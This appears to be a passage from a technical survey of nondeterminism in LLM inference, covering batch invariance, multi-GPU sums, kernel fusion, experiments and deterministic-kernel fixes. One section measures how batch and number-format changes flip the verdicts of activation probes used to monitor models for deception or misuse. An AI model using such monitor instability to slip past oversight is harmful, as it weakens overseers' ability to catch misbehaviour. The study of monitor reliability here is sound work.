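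The result can also depend on how the engine divides up a single request. In chunked prefill, an engine processes a long prompt in several pieces, so the keys of earlier pieces are already in the KV cache when it reaches a later one. Some kernels handle cached keys and new keys separately. Thinking Machines Lab gives an example with blocks of 32 keys, 80 cached keys and 48 new ones:

| State of the cache | Blocks over cached keys | Blocks over new keys | Total |
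|---|---|---|---|
| Empty, all 128 keys new | none | 32, 32, 32, 32 | 4 |
| 80 cached, 48 new | 32, 32, 16 | 32, 16 | 5 |

The first two blocks are the same in both cases, but the boundaries differ after key 64. The 1,000th token of a text gets the same bits every time only if its sum over the keys is done in the same order whether the cache holds 999 earlier tokens, as in decode, or none, as in an unbroken prefill. Prefix caching, in which an engine reuses the stored keys and values of an earlier request that began with the same text, raises the same problem.

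### Kernel selection

A kernel can be batch-invariant by itself while the engine's choice of kernel is not. Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *DETENT*, trace three such choices in vLLM and SGLang, another open-source serving engine:

- FlashAttention-3 sets both its number of splits and the width of its tiles from the batch.
- In mixture-of-experts layers, the engine looks up the kernel's settings in a table that someone has tuned in advance for a list of token counts. It uses the row nearest to the batch's token count, so one more request can move the whole batch to another row.
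- When several GPUs add their partial results, the engine chooses the algorithm by the size of the message in bytes, which is proportional to the number of tokens in the batch.

Changing a kernel's settings does not always change the result. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, all 18 tuned settings for the expert kernel produced results bit-for-bit identical to those from the setting that SGLang's deterministic mode always uses. But when Xin and colleagues compared two tile widths for FlashAttention-3 on attention heads with 64 features, 31 of 32 log-probabilities differed.

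They argue that measurement is the only way to tell which settings give identical results, because the source code doesn't show it. Measuring every configuration is impractical. FlashAttention-3 alone has 18,472 configurations at one head size in bf16, and they estimate that running each once would take a four-GPU machine 4.8 days. Yang and colleagues offer an alternative program that compares the machine-level code of two compiled kernels to prove that they return the same bits. It sorted their matrix kernels into the correct groups. For reductions and normalizations, it failed to match some kernels that do return the same bits, so it found up to 2.5 times as many groups as there really were.

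Engines often also limit the number of shapes because they use CUDA graphs. To avoid the overhead of launching kernels one at a time, they record the whole kernel sequence of a decode step for certain batch sizes and replay it. According to Zhao and colleagues, a step with 31 tokens can run in a recording made for 32, with one dummy token as padding. The shapes that the kernels receive then change only when the batch grows past a recorded size, so a test comparing batch sizes 31 and 32 may show no difference even though one comparing 32 and 33 would.

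The content of the other requests normally has no effect, but Xin and colleagues mention an exception in some 8-bit formats. An engine that stores activations in 8 bits first rescales them to fit the format's narrow range. If it computes one scale for the whole batch at run time, an unusually large activation in one request changes how the activations in every other request are rounded. Engines can avoid this by using a separate scale for each token or scales fixed in advance.

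### Position invariance

Most kernels are position-invariant, meaning that a request's result stays the same when the request moves to another place in a batch of the same shape. This is a weaker property than batch invariance. Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) observed in *LLM-42* that most kernels used in inference apply the same reduction order to every row of a given input shape and change it only when the shape changes.

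Zhao and colleagues define both properties formally. Let F_n be the kernel for a batch X of n requests. It is batch-invariant if

x_i = x′_j implies F_n(X)_i = F_m(X′)_j

for all batch sizes n and m and all positions i and j. It is position-invariant if F_n(PX) = P F_n(X) for every permutation P, which means that reordering the inputs only reorders the outputs. Batch invariance implies position invariance, but a kernel that uses one tree for 16 rows and another for 32 has only the weaker property.

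| Kernel | Batch-invariant | Position-invariant |
|---|---|---|
| RMSNorm, standard | no | yes |
| Softmax, standard | no | yes |
| Matrix multiplication, standard | no | yes |
| Matrix multiplication, stream-K | no | no |
| FlashAttention with split-KV | no | no |
| FlashAttention without split-KV | yes | yes |
| Ring all-reduce | no | no |
| All-reduce with a fixed tree | yes | yes |

The stream-K entry follows Thinking Machines Lab. The other entries follow Zhao and colleagues, who classified the versions in their own software. The entry for FlashAttention without split-KV assumes a constant tile width, which FlashAttention-3 does not guarantee by default.

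Position invariance makes controlled comparisons much easier. If every kernel in a stack has it, a researcher can run a baseline prompt and an edited prompt in batches of the same shape and know that neither the other prompts nor the position in the batch affects the result. Some of the repairs described later also rely on position invariance and pad batches to keep their shape constant.

### Several GPUs

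Large models often need more than one GPU, and different ways of dividing them affect rounding differently. In pipeline parallelism, each GPU holds some of the layers and passes its activations to the next. No sum is split across GPUs, so moving a layer to another GPU of the same type does not change its arithmetic. Zhang and colleagues therefore treat the number of pipeline stages as harmless. However, if the engine also cuts the batch into smaller pieces to keep all stages busy, the kernels process different batch sizes. Data parallelism, in which every GPU holds the whole model and serves some of the requests, also changes the result only through the batch size.

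Tensor parallelism splits individual matrix multiplications, in two ways. In a column-parallel layer, each GPU holds some of the output columns of the weight matrix and computes the complete sums for them. In a row-parallel layer, each GPU holds a slice of the inner dimension and computes only part of every sum:

XW = X₁W₁ + X₂W₂ + … + X_C W_C,

where C is the number of GPUs. The GPUs then perform an all-reduce, which adds these partial results and gives every GPU the total. Engines pair the two types so that the column-parallel layer's output is already divided in the way the row-parallel layer needs. A typical transformer layer therefore has two row-parallel multiplications, one at the end of the attention block and one at the end of the feed-forward block.

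With K = 4,096, one GPU adds all 4,096 products. Two GPUs add 2,048 each and then combine two partial sums, and four GPUs add 1,024 each and combine four. The effect is similar to split-K, but the number of GPUs sets the number of parts. For column-parallel layers, Zhang and colleagues state that the number of GPUs has no effect. This is true if the kernel stays the same, but splitting the layer gives each GPU a narrower matrix, and a library that selects kernels by shape may choose a different kernel.

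Rounding the partial results can change more outputs than reordering the sum. Engines commonly exchange partial results in bf16, so each GPU rounds its share before the all-reduce. A single GPU would keep the whole sum in fp32 and round once. With two partial results of similar size, the extra rounding changes roughly a quarter of the outputs by a bf16 step, compared with the earlier estimate of one in 1,400 for reordering an fp32 sum.

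The all-reduce also adds numbers in a particular order. A ring all-reduce cuts the data into sections and starts each section's sum at a different GPU. With four GPUs, one section might get ((p₁ + p₂) + p₃) + p₄ and the next ((p₂ + p₃) + p₄) + p₁. A larger batch moves the section boundaries, so the same token can fall into a different section and be summed in a different order. With two GPUs the order doesn't matter, because there is only one addition and swapping its inputs doesn't change the result. This fits a result from Zhang and colleagues, who ran models with batch-invariant kernels on one, two, four and eight GPUs. Changing the batch size had no effect on the generated text with one or two GPUs, but it did with more. The text still differed between one GPU and two, as one would expect, because two GPUs split each sum into two parts.

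### Compilation and fusion

In a bf16 model, eager execution usually rounds the result of every operation to bf16, while a fused kernel can round only the final result. For example, the next bf16 number above 1 is 1.0078. If 0.003 is added to 1 twice in separate operations, the answer is 1, because each sum rounds down to 1. A fused kernel that rounds only the final result computes 1.006 and rounds it to 1.0078.

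The fused result is closer to the exact one, as it usually is when fusion only removes roundings, but it still differs from the eager reference by a full bf16 step. Many parts of a layer can be fused this way. One example is adding a block's output to the residual stream and then normalizing the sum. The eager version rounds the sum to bf16 before normalizing it, while a fused kernel may normalize the unrounded sum and round only the copy it stores.

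Compilers also combine a multiplication and an addition into one instruction, called a fused multiply-add, which computes x · y + z and rounds only the final result. Separate instructions round the product first. With three significant decimal digits, 1.01 × 1.01 = 1.0201 rounds to 1.02, so subtracting 1.02 gives 0, while the fused instruction gives 0.0001. The effect is largest when the product and the added number nearly cancel.

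A compiler may be able to generate many versions of the same kernel, with different tile sizes and numbers of warps. An autotuner runs the candidates and keeps the fastest. Yang and colleagues point out that these versions are mathematically equivalent but may not produce identical bits. Because timings vary, the autotuner can choose different kernels on two machines with identical GPUs and software, or on one machine after a fresh compilation. A graphics driver update can also change the rounding of an unchanged program if it ships without final machine code, because the driver generates that code when the program loads. Anyone who wants to reproduce a result exactly should therefore save the compiled kernels and autotuning choices and record the driver version.

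### From single operations to a whole engine

A test of one operation uses fixed inputs. In a running model, an operation late in the network receives inputs that already differ, and later steps may round the differences away or enlarge them. The size of a difference measured in isolation is therefore a poor guide to its importance. The difference of 1669.25 in the matrix test comes from inputs that almost cancel, while a change in the last bit of an expert router's score can send a token to a different expert.

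Batch-invariant kernels do not guarantee that a complete engine is deterministic. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) point out in *Vosti* that the scheduler and the cache determine what each kernel receives, so an invariant kernel still returns different results if the engine gives it different inputs. They tested SGLang's deterministic mode with Triton attention on Llama-3.1-8B by comparing complete vectors of logits bit for bit. All 296 comparisons between different batches matched, as did all 90 between different prefill chunks. But when they computed the same positions once in decode and once in prefill, only 3 of 384 pairs matched. On Gemma3-4B, the same settings produced 40 mismatches in 296 comparisons between different batches. A pass on one model therefore does not guarantee a pass on another with the same engine. These counts also do not distinguish a change in one logit's last bit from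 a change in the model's answer.

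## Whole-model experiments that change one setting

Changing the batch size, the GPU or the number format can make a model compute different numbers for the same text, or generate different text. Two runs process the same text until a small difference in the logits reverses a near-tie between two tokens. Each generated token becomes part of the model's input, so the two runs have different inputs from then on. Most of the difference between their activations then comes from the text, and very little from rounding.

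*MarginGate* measures how abrupt this transition is by comparing the keys and values stored for one request in a batch of eight with those from a reference run on batch-invariant kernels. In the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the difference stayed flat as long as both runs generated the same tokens. At the first differing token, it jumped to 41 times its earlier size for keys and 44 times for values. Four other models, with 1 to 14 billion weights, showed the same pattern, with 12- to 82-fold jumps.

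A further test in the paper copied keys and values from the reference run into the batched run only at positions where the tokens would otherwise differ. An average of 1 to 2.5 of these repairs per answer were enough to reproduce the reference text exactly in all four models tested. Rounding errors remained at the other positions but did not change the text.

An experiment can isolate numerical changes by comparing activations at the end of the prompt or by using teacher forcing. To measure how often the text changes, it should count tokens only up to the first difference. By this measure, *MarginGate* found that batching changed 0.3% to 1.3% of tokens in five models on two mathematics benchmarks and one programming benchmark.

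### One thousand completions of one prompt

Thinking Machines Lab gave Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct, a mixture-of-experts model with 235 billion weights, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero (greedy decoding). The model generated 1,000 tokens each time and produced 80 distinct answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times.

All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At token 103, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". Those eight account for at most eight of the 80 distinct texts, so the other 992 must have diverged later into at least 72.

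With batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 answers were the same. This is strong evidence that the standard kernels caused the variation, since the prompt, weights and decoding method did not change. However, the experiment replaced the normalization, matrix multiplication and attention kernels together, so it does not show which operation was responsible. It also used only one prompt and compared only text, so it does not show how far the logits had already moved before token 103.

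*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a smaller test that varied the batch directly. Qwen3-8B, running in vLLM, answered one prompt by itself, in batches of 8, 32 and 128 identical prompts, and among 128 mixed prompts. Only the answer from the batch of eight differed from the one produced without batching, starting at token 58. A larger batch therefore does not necessarily cause a larger change. As the paper notes, the result shows that changing the batch can alter an answer, but not how often it does.

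### Activations at the end of the prompt

Khatri ran Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-4B in fp32, fp16 and bf16, with batch sizes of 4, 8 and 16. The inputs were 10,662 sentences from film reviews, 5,159 text messages and 817 questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions. Each model generated 20 tokens per input by greedy decoding. For the last prompt token and generated tokens 5, 10 and 20, Khatri recorded the residual stream after the third layer and at 50%, 75% and 100% of the model's depth.

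PyTorch's deterministic mode was on throughout, so differences between runs should come from the changed setting and not from run-to-run variation. At the last token of the prompt, both runs have read exactly the same text, so any difference there is a change in numbers alone. Khatri measured it as the length of the difference between two activation vectors, divided by the length of one of them:

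‖x_a − x_b‖ / ‖x_a‖.

The medians were:

| What changed | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch size, in fp32 | 0 | 0 | 0.0000005 |
| Batch size, in fp16 | 0.0017 | 0.0013 | overflow |
| Batch size, in bf16 | 0.013 | 0.010 | 0.0049 |
| Format, from fp32 to bf16 | 0.010 (GPU also changed) | 0.0085 (GPU also changed) | 0.0044 |

Changing the batch size moved activations nearly eight times as much in bf16 as in fp16, as expected from the formats' step sizes. In both formats, a typical entry of the activation vector moved by two to four steps.

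For Gemma, changing the batch size in bf16 moved activations slightly more than converting the model from fp32 to bf16. This can happen because a comparison of two bf16 runs includes rounding errors from both, while a comparison with fp32 includes errors from only one. If the errors in the two bf16 runs were independent and equally large, the distance between those runs would be √2, or about 1.4, times their distance from fp32. The measured ratio is 1.1, which suggests that the two runs share some of their rounding error. The other two models needed a different GPU for fp32, so only Gemma allows this comparison without a change of hardware.

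Khatri also checked whether larger batches push activations steadily in one direction. If they did, the distance between batches of 4 and 16 would be the sum of the distances from 4 to 8 and from 8 to 16. But all three distances were about equal in all 224 non-fp32 cases he compared. The rounding error at each batch size behaves like an independent random draw, so subtracting a fixed offset cannot correct for it.

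The errors also grew little with depth. They were typically 1.6 times as large at the deeper layers as at the third layer, whereas worst-case bounds allow exponential growth. The overall arrangement of the activation vectors was almost unchanged, but close neighbours sometimes swapped places. After a batch-size change in bf16, about 95% of an input's ten nearest neighbours stayed the same. A method that relies on which examples lie closest together is therefore more sensitive to these errors than one that uses broad directions.

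### Overflow in fp16

Gemma has no fp16 result because of overflow, not rounding. Undefined values filled 80% of the stored arrays and appeared in every dataset, at every batch size and at all four token positions. Users had already reported the problem and traced it to how Gemma scales its token vectors, combined with large weights after normalization.

Greedy decoding kept picking tokens even though the logits were not numbers. The third-layer activations still looked valid during generation, but they were computed on meaningless text. Khatri therefore excluded every comparison involving Gemma in fp16. Checking the logits for infinite or undefined values would have caught this failure, but a repeatability check might have missed it.

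### Prompt length can hide the effect

Khatri padded every input to 128 tokens, so his results cover a single prompt length. Results at other lengths can be very different. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, ran fixed sequences of tokens through small models alone and in batches, and measured the change in the gap between the two highest logits. With Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct in bf16, the share of positions where the gap changed was:

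| Sequence length | Batch of 8 | Batch of 16 | Batch of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 53.8% | 54.8% | 54.8% |
| 320 | 54.1% | 54.3% | 0% |
| 384 | 53.5% | 54.3% | 0% |
| 512 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Someone who tested only sequences of 512 tokens, or only 384 tokens with a batch of 32, would wrongly conclude that the stack is batch-invariant. The library probably just happens to choose kernels with the same order of additions for those shapes. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty warn that their zero results apply only to one model, one kernel library and one type of GPU.

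The same caution applies to Khatri's fp32 results. At the end of the prompt, the activations of Llama and Qwen were bitwise identical across batch sizes, but Gemma's were not. Llama and Qwen ran in fp32 on an NVIDIA A100 and Gemma on an L4, so either the model or the GPU could explain the difference. These results do not show that fp32 is batch-invariant in general.

Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty also ran each sequence alone twice, which Khatri's study did not do. No top token changed between the two single runs in any valid experiment. This control supports the claim that batching caused the flips they found in batched runs.

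### How often the text changes

Khatri had not saved the generated tokens, but he could reconstruct them at the four recorded positions from the saved logits. Changing the batch size had the following effects:

| Format | First generated token differs | Token 20 differs |
|---|---|---|
| fp32 | 0% | 0% |
| fp16 (Llama and Qwen only) | 0.4% | 3.6% |
| bf16 | 2.1% | 25% |

If every token were equally likely to flip, the bf16 result would correspond to a flip in about 1.5% of steps, a little above the range in *MarginGate*. One possible reason is that Khatri gave the models raw text to continue, without conversation markers. A film review can reasonably continue in many ways, so near-ties may be more common than in a mathematical solution.

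The fp16 result corresponds to about 0.2% of steps, roughly an eighth of the bf16 rate. This fits the margin condition for greedy decoding, because if small gaps between the top two logits are spread fairly evenly, an error one eighth as large reverses about one eighth as many of them.

Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found a similar ratio when they compared sequences run alone with the same sequences in a batch of 32. Qwen2.5-0.5B changed its top token at 320 of 32,640 positions in bf16, at 45 in fp16 and at none in fp32. They fed the model fixed text, so one change could not cause another. In a separate fp16 run, all 62 changes occurred at positions where the top two logits were less than 0.05 apart, which was true of only 4.3% of positions.

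Flips could still occur in fp32, even though none were observed. In the same model, the change in the gap had a standard deviation about 870 times smaller in fp32 than in fp16. Dividing the fp16 flip rate from Khatri's study by that factor gives about two flips per million tokens. His fp32 comparisons covered roughly 340,000 generated tokens, so fewer than one flip would be expected. At the same rate, a 10,000-token answer would have about a 2% chance of containing one. This estimate combines results from different models, so it gives only an order of magnitude.

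Changing the number format alters the output text more than most changes of batch size do. Du and Khan (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, compared bf16 with fp16 on identical hardware, using six models with 1.1 to 7 billion weights and three benchmarks. The two formats produced different answers for between 49% and 100% of prompts. Du and Khan then recomputed only the final matrix multiplication in fp32 when the top two logits were close. On one type of GPU, this raised the share of identical answers by 22 to 36 percentage points, so a substantial part of the disagreement arose in that last step. At batch sizes of eight or more, the benefit disappeared because errors from the rest of the network dominated.

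### Probes and changed verdicts

A probe is a small classifier that uses a model's activations to predict something, such as whether a text message is spam. Developers also use probes to monitor deployed models for deception or misuse. They usually train a probe on activations from one configuration, but the deployed model may run with different batch sizes or in a different number format.

To test whether this matters, Khatri trained probes to recognize positive film reviews and spam. He used logistic regression and two small neural networks, with a separate probe for each model, format, depth and token position. Removing Gemma's fp16 runs left 768 probes. He trained each probe on activations recorded with a batch size of 4 in one format and tested it on the other batch sizes and formats.

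Changing the configuration never moved a probe's accuracy at the end of the prompt by more than 0.47 percentage points. But individual answers can change while accuracy stays the same, because accuracy depends only on how many answers are right. For example, if a probe classifies 1,000 messages and a new configuration makes 14 right answers wrong and 14 wrong answers right, 28 answers change without affecting its accuracy.

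Khatri therefore compared the verdicts on each example, using probes trained in fp32 on the models' last layer:

| Position that the probe reads | All verdicts that changed | Same tokens in both runs | Different tokens | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of prompt | 0.08% | 0.07% | 0.11% | 0.04 |
| Generated token 5 | 0.87% | 0.12% | 3.75% | 0.18 |
| Generated token 10 | 1.64% | 0.13% | 7.48% | 0.23 |
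| Generated token 20 | 2.76% | 0.15% | 12.87% | 0.31 |

At token 20, nine times as many verdicts changed as you would expect from the difference in accuracy. The changes largely cancelled out, with 6,671 verdicts changing in one direction and 6,813 in the other. A user of a monitoring system would see about as many new alarms as missing ones.

About 96% of the changed verdicts at token 20 came from the one-fifth of examples in which the generated text had diverged. In those examples, the probe received different text, so a different verdict is not necessarily an error. Where the recorded tokens matched, the rate of changed verdicts stayed below 0.2% at every position. Some of those changes may also come from text that differed only between the recorded positions.

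The first row of the table compares verdicts at the end of the prompt, where both runs had the same input. Verdicts changed for 0.11% of the examples whose text later diverged and for 0.07% of the others. The examples that diverged may have been harder to classify from the start, but this gap is far too small to explain a rate of 12.9%. Feeding both configurations the same generated tokens would test this explanation more directly.

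In bf16, changing the batch size flipped 2.1% of the model's first tokens but only 0.14% of the probe verdicts at the same position. A probe chooses between two classes that are usually well separated, while the model chooses among more than 100,000 tokens, and the top two are often nearly tied.

A model's output text can also change without a change in its behaviour. *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (2026) reports that batch changes altered 0.51% of the labels on safety tests and 0.14% of those on capability tests. Reviewers read 63 candidate cases and found that only 17 were genuine changes in behaviour. In most of the others, the automatic scorer had reacted to something superficial, such as a differently worded refusal. Per-example comparisons can reveal effects that averages hide, but they can also exaggerate effects if the scoring is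 unreliable.

### Limits of Khatri's study

Khatri's comparisons of batch sizes can support a causal claim because the two runs in each pair used the same GPU, software and format. His comparisons between fp32 and the 16-bit formats are weaker for Llama and Qwen. Their fp32 weights did not fit on the L4, so he ran the fp32 versions on an A100, and any difference could come from the format, the GPU or both. The results from comparisons on the same GPU support the same conclusions about probes, but the study cannot isolate the effect of the GPU.

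The largest batch had only 16 inputs, while a busy server may process hundreds. All three models have only 4 to 8 billion weights and are dense, meaning they have no expert routing. With expert routing, activations at the prompt might differ by much more than 1%. Khatri also did not use tensor parallelism or a serving engine that forms new batches as requests arrive.

The probe results also come from two fairly easy tasks. Safety monitors often have to keep false alarms very rare and distinguish classes that are less clearly separated, so Khatri expects them to be more sensitive. He also trained each probe only once, so it is unclear how a change of 0.47 points compares with the effect of changing the random seed. The study is a single preprint. Its flip rates are consistent with those of the other experiments, but those experiments don't provide comparable support for its probe results.

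### GPU count, GPU type and long answers

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, studied settings that Khatri left out. NeurIPS accepted the paper under the title *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. The researchers used vLLM to run two ordinary chat models and two reasoning models, which write long chains of thought before they answer. Each model had 7 to 8 billion weights. The benchmarks were AIME'24 (30 competition mathematics problems), MATH500 (500 mathematics problems) and three sets of programming tasks.

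Each model ran in 12 configurations, one for each combination of two GPU types (L40S and A100), two GPU counts (2 and 4) and three batch sizes (8, 16 and 32). All 12 were repeated in bf16, fp16 and fp32. The reasoning models could generate up to 32,768 tokens per answer.

Yuan and colleagues measured numerical changes separately from changes in the text. For each problem, they used only the tokens before any of the answers diverged and calculated how much the chosen token's probability varied between configurations. The standard deviation was about 0.002 to 0.006 in bf16 and 0.0003 to 0.0009 in fp16. These shifts are small, but a long answer has thousands of tokens, and a shift can change the text wherever the two most likely tokens are nearly tied.

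On MATH500, the text changed as follows across the 12 configurations:

| Model | Problems with differing answers, bf16 | fp16 | fp32 | Standard deviation of accuracy, bf16 (points) | Standard deviation of length, bf16 (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | 99.6% | 86.0% | 5.8% | 1.0 | 2,774 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B (reasoning) | 100% | 87.8% | 6.0% | 1.6 | 4,015 |
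| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 90.2% | 37.6% | 1.8% | 0.8 | 53 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 77.6% | 36.0% | 9.2% | 0.9 | 124 |

In bf16, the reasoning models produced at least two different outputs for nearly every problem, yet accuracy varied by only one or two points. The length of their answers varied far more. In research on shortening models' reasoning, a method might therefore appear to shorten answers by 1,000 tokens only because the baseline ran in a different configuration.

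Some of the paper's fp32 percentages are inconsistent. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the text gives 2.2% but the table gives 5.8%. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, one table shows 1.8% of problems diverging and another shows none. Either way, fp32 greatly reduced divergence without eliminating it. On the hardest programming tasks, one reasoning model still gave differing answers to 24% of the problems in fp32, and the other to 30%.

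### The nine-point spread on AIME

The abstract of the paper mentions up to 9% variation in accuracy and a difference of 9,000 tokens in length. Both figures are standard deviations for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on AIME'24 in bf16, and the gap between the best and worst configuration can be larger. AIME'24 has only 30 problems, so a single problem is worth 3.3 points. On the A100s, the model solved the following numbers of problems:

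| Format and GPUs | Batch of 8 | Batch of 16 | Batch of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| bf16, 2 GPUs | 14 | 14 | 11 |
| bf16, 4 GPUs | 13 | 16 | 14 |
| fp32, 2 or 4 GPUs | 13 | 13 | 13 |

The model solved an average of 13.7 problems in bf16, slightly more than the 13 it solved in fp32, so these results do not suggest that bf16 makes it worse. But a researcher who compared two models with one run each could easily mistake a difference of three problems for progress.

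Yuan and colleagues also tested random sampling, averaging accuracy over repeated runs. With 16 runs per configuration, the same model's average on AIME'24 had a standard deviation of 1.7 points across six configurations in bf16 and 1.2 points in fp32. With 64 runs, the standard deviation was lower in bf16 (0.4 points) than in fp32 (0.7 points). On MATH500, fp32 gave the lower standard deviation for all four models.

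They attribute this variation mainly to limited precision rather than to the model's own randomness. This is only partly convincing, because a rounding error may cause two sampled answers to diverge, but how much they differ afterwards depends on how varied the model's answers are. Multiplying the spreads on AIME'24 by the square root of the number of runs gives a standard deviation of roughly 3 to 7 points for a single sampled run. The spread of the greedy bf16 runs on the A100s was 5.4 points. So for this model, a greedy run in a new configuration is about as noisy as a single sampled run.

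### Which setting is responsible

Because the 12 configurations cover every combination, a reader can compare pairs that differ in one setting. On two A100s, the model solved three fewer problems when the batch size increased from 16 to 32. At a batch size of 32, it solved three more with four GPUs than with two. Changing either setting alone can therefore change the result. But Yuan and colleagues do not report repeated runs of the same configuration, so run-to-run variation could in principle have contributed.

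The comparison between GPU types is harder to interpret because an A100 and an L40S differ in processor count and other hardware, and the library may choose different kernels for them. The experiment shows that changing the GPU type can change an answer, but not which difference is responsible.

Yuan and colleagues also conclude that instability tends to be greater with smaller batches, with more GPUs and on the A100. Their figure for a batch size of 8 is the variation between GPU types and counts when the batch size stays at 8, so it does not measure the effect of changing the batch size. The differences are small. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on MATH500 in bf16, the standard deviation of the token probability was 0.0038 with batches of 8 and 0.0034 with batches of 32. Using more GPUs usually increased variation on the L40S but often reduced it on the A100. Yuan and colleagues suggest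 that smaller batches need more sequential steps, which accumulate more error, but they did not test this explanation.

### LayerCast

Full fp32 inference uses roughly twice as much memory and time as bf16. As a compromise, Yuan and colleagues propose LayerCast, which stores the weights of the linear layers in bf16, converts each layer's weights to fp32 just before multiplication, and does all calculations in fp32. LayerCast uses 34% less memory than full fp32, but it keeps the slower fp32 arithmetic.

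With LayerCast, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B solved 13 AIME'24 problems in each of the six A100 configurations, as it did in fp32. Its accuracy on the easiest programming tasks still ranged from 73.1% to 74.2%. LayerCast does not keep the order of additions constant, so results can still depend on the batch size and the number of GPUs, but it makes the differences so small that they rarely change a token. For evaluations that rely on a single greedy run, Yuan and colleagues recommend fp32. Otherwise, they recommend sampling randomly over several runs and reporting the mean accuracy, the average answer length and error bars.

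## Building inference that gives the same bits

Higher precision makes rounding differences smaller but still lets the order of additions change. Engineers can instead keep the number format and make the engine add every sum in a constant order. If the output then stops varying, that is evidence that the changing order caused the variation.

### Batch-invariant kernels

Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the kernels for RMSNorm, matrix multiplication and attention to make them batch-invariant.

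RMSNorm is the easiest operation to fix. One processor sums each whole row, regardless of the number of rows. Some processors are idle when the batch is small, but a small batch finishes quickly anyway. A kernel could instead split every row the same way at every batch size, which would be faster for small batches but add unnecessary work for large ones.

For matrix multiplication, Thinking Machines Lab compiled one configuration and used it for every shape. The tile size and the tensor-core instruction stay constant, and the kernel never splits a sum among processors. The kernel loses the most speed on very small batches, which leave most of each tile empty. Thinking Machines Lab put the overall loss at about 20% compared with cuBLAS. Gond and colleagues found a much larger loss for a matrix from Llama-3.1-8B on an H100, where cuBLAS reached 527 trillion operations per second and the batch-invariant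 kernel reached 194. That kernel also lacks several of cuBLAS's optimizations for recent GPUs, so invariance accounts for only part of the gap.

Attention needs two fixes. The first is for kernels that handle cached and new keys separately, as in the earlier example with 128 keys. The engine writes the new keys and values into the cache before attention starts, so the kernel always reads one continuous sequence and splits it in the same places.

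The second repair concerns split-KV. Always using four splits would remove the dependence on other requests, but the result would still depend on how the engine processes the request itself. When the engine generates text one token at a time, the keys for token 1,000 are split after keys 250, 500 and 750. If the same token is part of a 2,000-token prompt, each split holds 500 keys, and the only boundary before token 1,000 is after key 500.

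Thinking Machines Lab therefore fixed the size of the splits and let their number vary. If each split holds up to 256 keys, 1,000 keys form three full splits and one of 232, with boundaries after keys 256, 512 and 768. The 2,000-token prompt has eight splits, but the boundaries before token 1,000 are the same. Its fourth split also contains keys 1,001 to 1,024, which token 1,000 must not use. The kernel gives them a weight of exactly zero, so they don't change the sum.

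These are the kernels that gave 1,000 identical answers to the Feynman prompt. To measure the cost, Thinking Machines Lab had Qwen3-8B generate 1,000 texts of 90 to 110 tokens on one GPU:

| Version of vLLM | Time |
|---|---|
| Default | 26 seconds |
| Deterministic, unoptimized | 55 seconds |
| Deterministic, better attention kernel | 42 seconds |

The best deterministic version took 62% longer than the default. Thinking Machines Lab attributes much of the slowdown to vLLM's unoptimized support for FlexAttention, the PyTorch tool the demonstration used for attention.

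### Tree-based kernels for several GPUs

These kernels don't give the same bits when tensor parallelism uses a different number of GPUs. Zhang and colleagues solved this with one addition tree that covers both the work inside each GPU and the all-reduce between them. Suppose the kernel cuts a long sum into eight pieces with totals t₁ to t₈. It always adds them as

((t₁ + t₂) + (t₃ + t₄)) + ((t₅ + t₆) + (t₇ + t₈)).

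One GPU performs all seven additions. With two GPUs, each computes one half of the expression and the all-reduce performs the final addition. With four, each GPU adds one pair and the all-reduce performs the additions in the last two levels.

The engine must also round the partial totals at the same points, whether or not it sends them to another GPU.

Zhang and colleagues tested four models on competition mathematics problems, using random sampling with fixed seeds. They combined three batch sizes (8, 16 and 32) with one, two, four and eight GPUs, which makes 12 configurations. The largest model did not fit on one GPU and ran in nine. On AIME'24, the average number of different answers per problem was:

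| Model | Configurations | Standard kernels | Batch-invariant kernels | Batch-invariant and tree-based kernels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 12 | 12.00 | 7.87 | 1 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 12 | 12.00 | 7.97 | 1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 12 | 9.60 | 7.20 | 1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 9 | 9.00 | 6.90 | 1 |

With batch-invariant kernels alone, one and two GPUs each give one answer whatever the batch size, while four and eight can each give up to three because of the ordinary all-reduce. That makes at most eight answers for the smaller models and seven for Qwen3-32B. The measured averages are just below these limits, which fits the expected cause, sums across GPUs. Adding the tree removed the remaining variation, which is strong evidence for that cause.

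Batch-invariant kernels alone barely reduced the size of the differences. Zhang and colleagues ran Qwen3-8B on the same problems and compared the probabilities of the five most likely tokens across configurations. The largest gap at each position averaged 0.0100 with standard kernels, 0.0091 with batch-invariant ones, and exactly zero with the tree.

In bf16, the tree-based matrix kernel ran at 63% of cuBLAS's speed at large batch sizes. It was slower mainly because it keeps more partial totals. On four H20 GPUs, with Qwen3-8B and a batch of 64, the batch-invariant kernels added 10% to 33% to the total latency and the tree added another 5% to 30%, for a combined increase of 22% to 63%.

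### SGLang's deterministic mode

In September 2025, SGLang added a deterministic mode based on Thinking Machines Lab's kernels. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* explains how SGLang's developers made the mode work with features that a busy server needs, such as chunked prefill.

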